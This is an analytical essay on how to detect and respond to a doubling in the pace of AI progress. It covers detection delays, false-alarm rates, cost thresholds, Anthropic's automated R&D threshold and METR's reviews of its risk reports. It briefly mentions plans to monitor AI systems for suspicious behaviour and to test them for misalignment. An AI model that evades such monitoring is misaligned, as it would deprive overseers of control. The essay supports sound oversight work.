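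Whether a faster pace lasts matters most for long-range forecasts. Someone preparing for next year's models also has reason to care about a temporary doubling of the pace, because the capabilities it brings forward remain after the pace returns to normal.

### What a delay costs

If the pace of progress doubles, each month before anyone notices adds an extra month's worth of progress at the old pace. The table applies this to the ECI, with an old rate of 15 points a year, and to the time horizon, with an old doubling time of four months.

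| Delay | Extra progress, at the old pace | ECI above the old trend | Time horizon compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3.8 points | 1.7 times as long |
| 6 months | 6 months | 7.5 points | 2.8 times as long |
| 12 months | 12 months | 15 points | 8 times as long |

After three months, the gap on the ECI is barely larger than the measurement error in a single leading model's score, which has a 90% interval of about three points either way. After a year the gap would be obvious, but by then models would be completing tasks eight times as long as planners had expected. If the pace kept increasing after it doubled, the gaps would be even larger.

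Reviewing the evidence and publishing the result add to the delay from detection. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the company's position as of 15 July, and METR published its review 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If the pace had already doubled by July, Anthropic made nearly four months more progress over those 16 weeks than it would have at the old pace.

### Checking after every release

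Monitors usually recheck the trend whenever a developer releases a model. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results are independent, ten checks in a year have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Real checks aren't independent, because each reuses the earlier data. For a simple test of the average of all the data so far, with equal amounts added each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is about 19%.

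That is still almost four times the intended false-alarm rate. In the example with a 10% base rate, the share of correct alarms falls from 64% to 32%. Frequent checks also catch more real doublings, but even if they caught every one, only 37% of alarms would be correct.

To keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 5%, a monitor has to lower the rate for each check, to about 1% in the simple test above. This stricter threshold makes real breaks take longer to detect. Watching several indices or companies also multiplies the number of checks, and a report that mentions only the index that moved leaves out how many others did not.

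### Cheap and costly responses

A response is worth making if its cost $C$ is less than the loss $L$ it would avert multiplied by the probability $P$ that the acceleration is real, so $P$ must exceed $C/L$. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that extra safety tests would cost a company 1 and avert a loss of 10 if the pace had doubled, while pausing the training of new models would cost 60 and avert a loss of 100.

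| Response | Probability needed | After one alarm (47%) | After a second, independent alarm (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | 10% | Worth it | Worth it |
| Stopping training | 60% | Not yet | Worth it |

The second alarm raises the probability to 88% only if it comes from separate evidence with the same hit and false-alarm rates. A second detector run on the same scores would raise it much less, because one model's lucky score could set off both.

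Waiting for confirmation reduces the benefit of stopping. Suppose the delay removes a fifth of that benefit, so that stopping averts a loss of 80 units instead of 100. Stopping training at the first alarm would lose 13 units on average, while stopping only after a confirming second alarm would gain about 4. If the delay removed more than about a third of the benefit, waiting would also lose on average, and the company would need a faster way to confirm alarms or a less disruptive response.

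### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, contains a rule of this kind. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated research and development if either a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or its models improve at twice the baseline pace, making two years' worth of progress in one.

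Under the second route, Anthropic can either observe the doubling or expect it. It compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

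The doubling refers to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3 of the policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, and Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1. The two readings differ greatly, because Cotra estimates that researchers would have to become about ten times as productive to double the pace of capabilities progress.

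According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets, if the threshold is reached. Zinner describes plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and test models more systematically for misalignment. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to taking them alone. Anthropic's own plans are closer to the extra tests in the example than to stopping training, so a fairly weak alarm should be enough to trigger them.

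### The February and August reports

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Most of its evaluations had become too easy for the models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

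The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the results would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

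Anthropic followed up with the five employees who initially chose a higher answer. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them and rated this a minor issue. But rechecking only the positive answers can remove false alarms and can't find misses, so it tends to lower the hit rate as well. In its original review, METR also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Employees learned from the survey's title and introduction that it was meant to help rule the capability in or out, and were asked in one table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR was sceptical of such surveys in general, because its own experiments had found that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly.

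More broadly, METR criticized Anthropic for looking for the wrong event. Anthropic had argued that AI could not fully automate research, but METR's concern was that progress could speed up dramatically well before full automation, for example if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR suggested tracking leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. It accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 largely because of its own evaluations and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of automated research. Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic wrote its report.

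According to the August report, leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic judged it had not reached the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

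The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

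METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR's disagreement with Anthropic was mild. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that point. Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it, using METR's findings for October.

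On 10 November Anthropic changed its position, writing in a filing for its stock market listing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's trajectory.

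Counting a company's expectations as evidence of faster progress shortens the delay in detecting it. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done, and a filing of 2 November acknowledged that Anthropic had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But nobody knows the false-alarm rate of a company's private forecasts. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

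### Why an estimate near 2 leaves the answer open

METR's estimate for October is a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold of 2 is near the middle of the interval. Treating the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a rough probability that the true ratio exceeds 2. That probability is 37% if the curve is centred on the estimate and 56% if it is centred on the middle of the interval, which is slightly lopsided around the estimate. An interval this wide can exclude 2 only if the estimate is below about 1.5 or above about 2.7.

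The real uncertainty is larger, because METR's other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. The ratio also depends on the baseline. Anthropic made relatively slow progress for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Comparing with the fastest extended period of progress before AI helped much, as the policy does, is a sensible protection against this, but someone still has to choose that period.

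The difference between 1.97 and 2 is therefore too small to argue over. On an index that normally rises 13.6 points a year, as Anthropic's did before Mythos Preview, it amounts to 0.4 points after a full year, far less than the uncertainty in one model's score.

Under a yes-or-no rule, Anthropic must give the same answer whether the probability that the ratio exceeds 2 is 45% or 1%. It could instead publish the probability and set different responses for different levels. In the cost example, a probability of 37% would be enough to justify the extra tests, but even 56% would not justify stopping training.

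### An acceleration without a known cause

Even a perfect detector can show only that a slope has changed. The cause also matters under Anthropic's policy, because a doubling that came entirely from hiring or more computing power would not count.

Todd listed several explanations for the jump at Mythos Preview. It could have been a fluke, catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run. Models might also have learned general skills for working independently, which would make scores on long tasks rise ever faster. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, though Todd doubted this at the time. Researchers reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but outside estimates were closer to 1.6 times, which Todd thought would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. All of these explanations predict the same high score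 for Mythos Preview, so the score can't be used to tell which is right.

Separating them requires other evidence, such as records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR had access to such records and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.7. The policy doesn't require AI to have doubled the pace by itself, so this could still meet the condition on causes. But the guess is itself quite uncertain, which adds to the uncertainty about the ratio.

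The cause also affects how long the faster pace is likely to last. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, argues that if unusually heavy use of compute explains the jump, later models may return to a slower pace, though perhaps still above the old trend. The policy's condition that the trend should lead to further acceleration also requires a forecast, which no breakpoint detector provides.

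### What to record in advance

If a monitor writes down a rule before seeing the data, anyone can score it later. The dispute over Anthropic shows why each part of the rule needs to be specific.

| Item | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Benchmarks, developers, and whether unreleased models count | METR's estimate was 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers |
| Detector | Baseline period, noise model, and how it chooses the break date | Two breakpoints gave ratios of 1.86 and 4.28 for Mythos Preview |
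| Threshold | The ratio, the certainty required, and the schedule of checks | The same evidence supported "less than 2" and "roughly 2" |
| Data vintage | A dated copy of all scores at every check | Newer internal models raised an estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 |

The choice of dates is also part of the metric. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, but outsiders usually have only the release date. If a company used a model internally for months before releasing it, an acceleration that began with that model would appear to start that many months later when measured by release dates.

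An estimate can change quickly with the version of the data behind it. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR put it at 1.9. Without a dated copy of the scores behind each figure, nobody could later tell how much of the difference came from new models and how much from a change of method.

Todd came close to registering a rule in advance by naming indicators to watch over the following three months, including Mythos Preview's time horizon at an 80% success rate, whether the next one or two big releases were above trend, Anthropic's revenue and the price of computing power. Todd expected a time horizon of about six hours, which anyone could check against a measurement. But Todd did not say how far above trend a release had to be, so a model one point above the line, as Claude Opus 4.7 was on Anthropic's index,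 could be counted as either on trend or above it.

A monitor should also log every check, including those that raise no alarm, because a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from alarms alone. Before using the rule, the monitor can run the whole procedure on simulated data with no trend break, but with the same release schedule and correlated noise, to see how often it raises a false alarm.

Companies can do this without revealing secrets. Anthropic could give METR a dated copy of its forecasts for future models and let METR publish their accuracy after the models are released. Anthropic could also publish a cryptographic hash of the forecasts, a short code calculated from the document that would let others confirm later that nobody had altered it.

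The rule should include a date for judging whether an acceleration has lasted. On Anthropic's index, the old rate was 13.6 points a year and double that is 27.2, so the midpoint is 20.4. A monitor who raises an alarm about a doubling could commit to checking the index one year later and recording the acceleration as reversed if the index rose by less than 20.4 points in that year.
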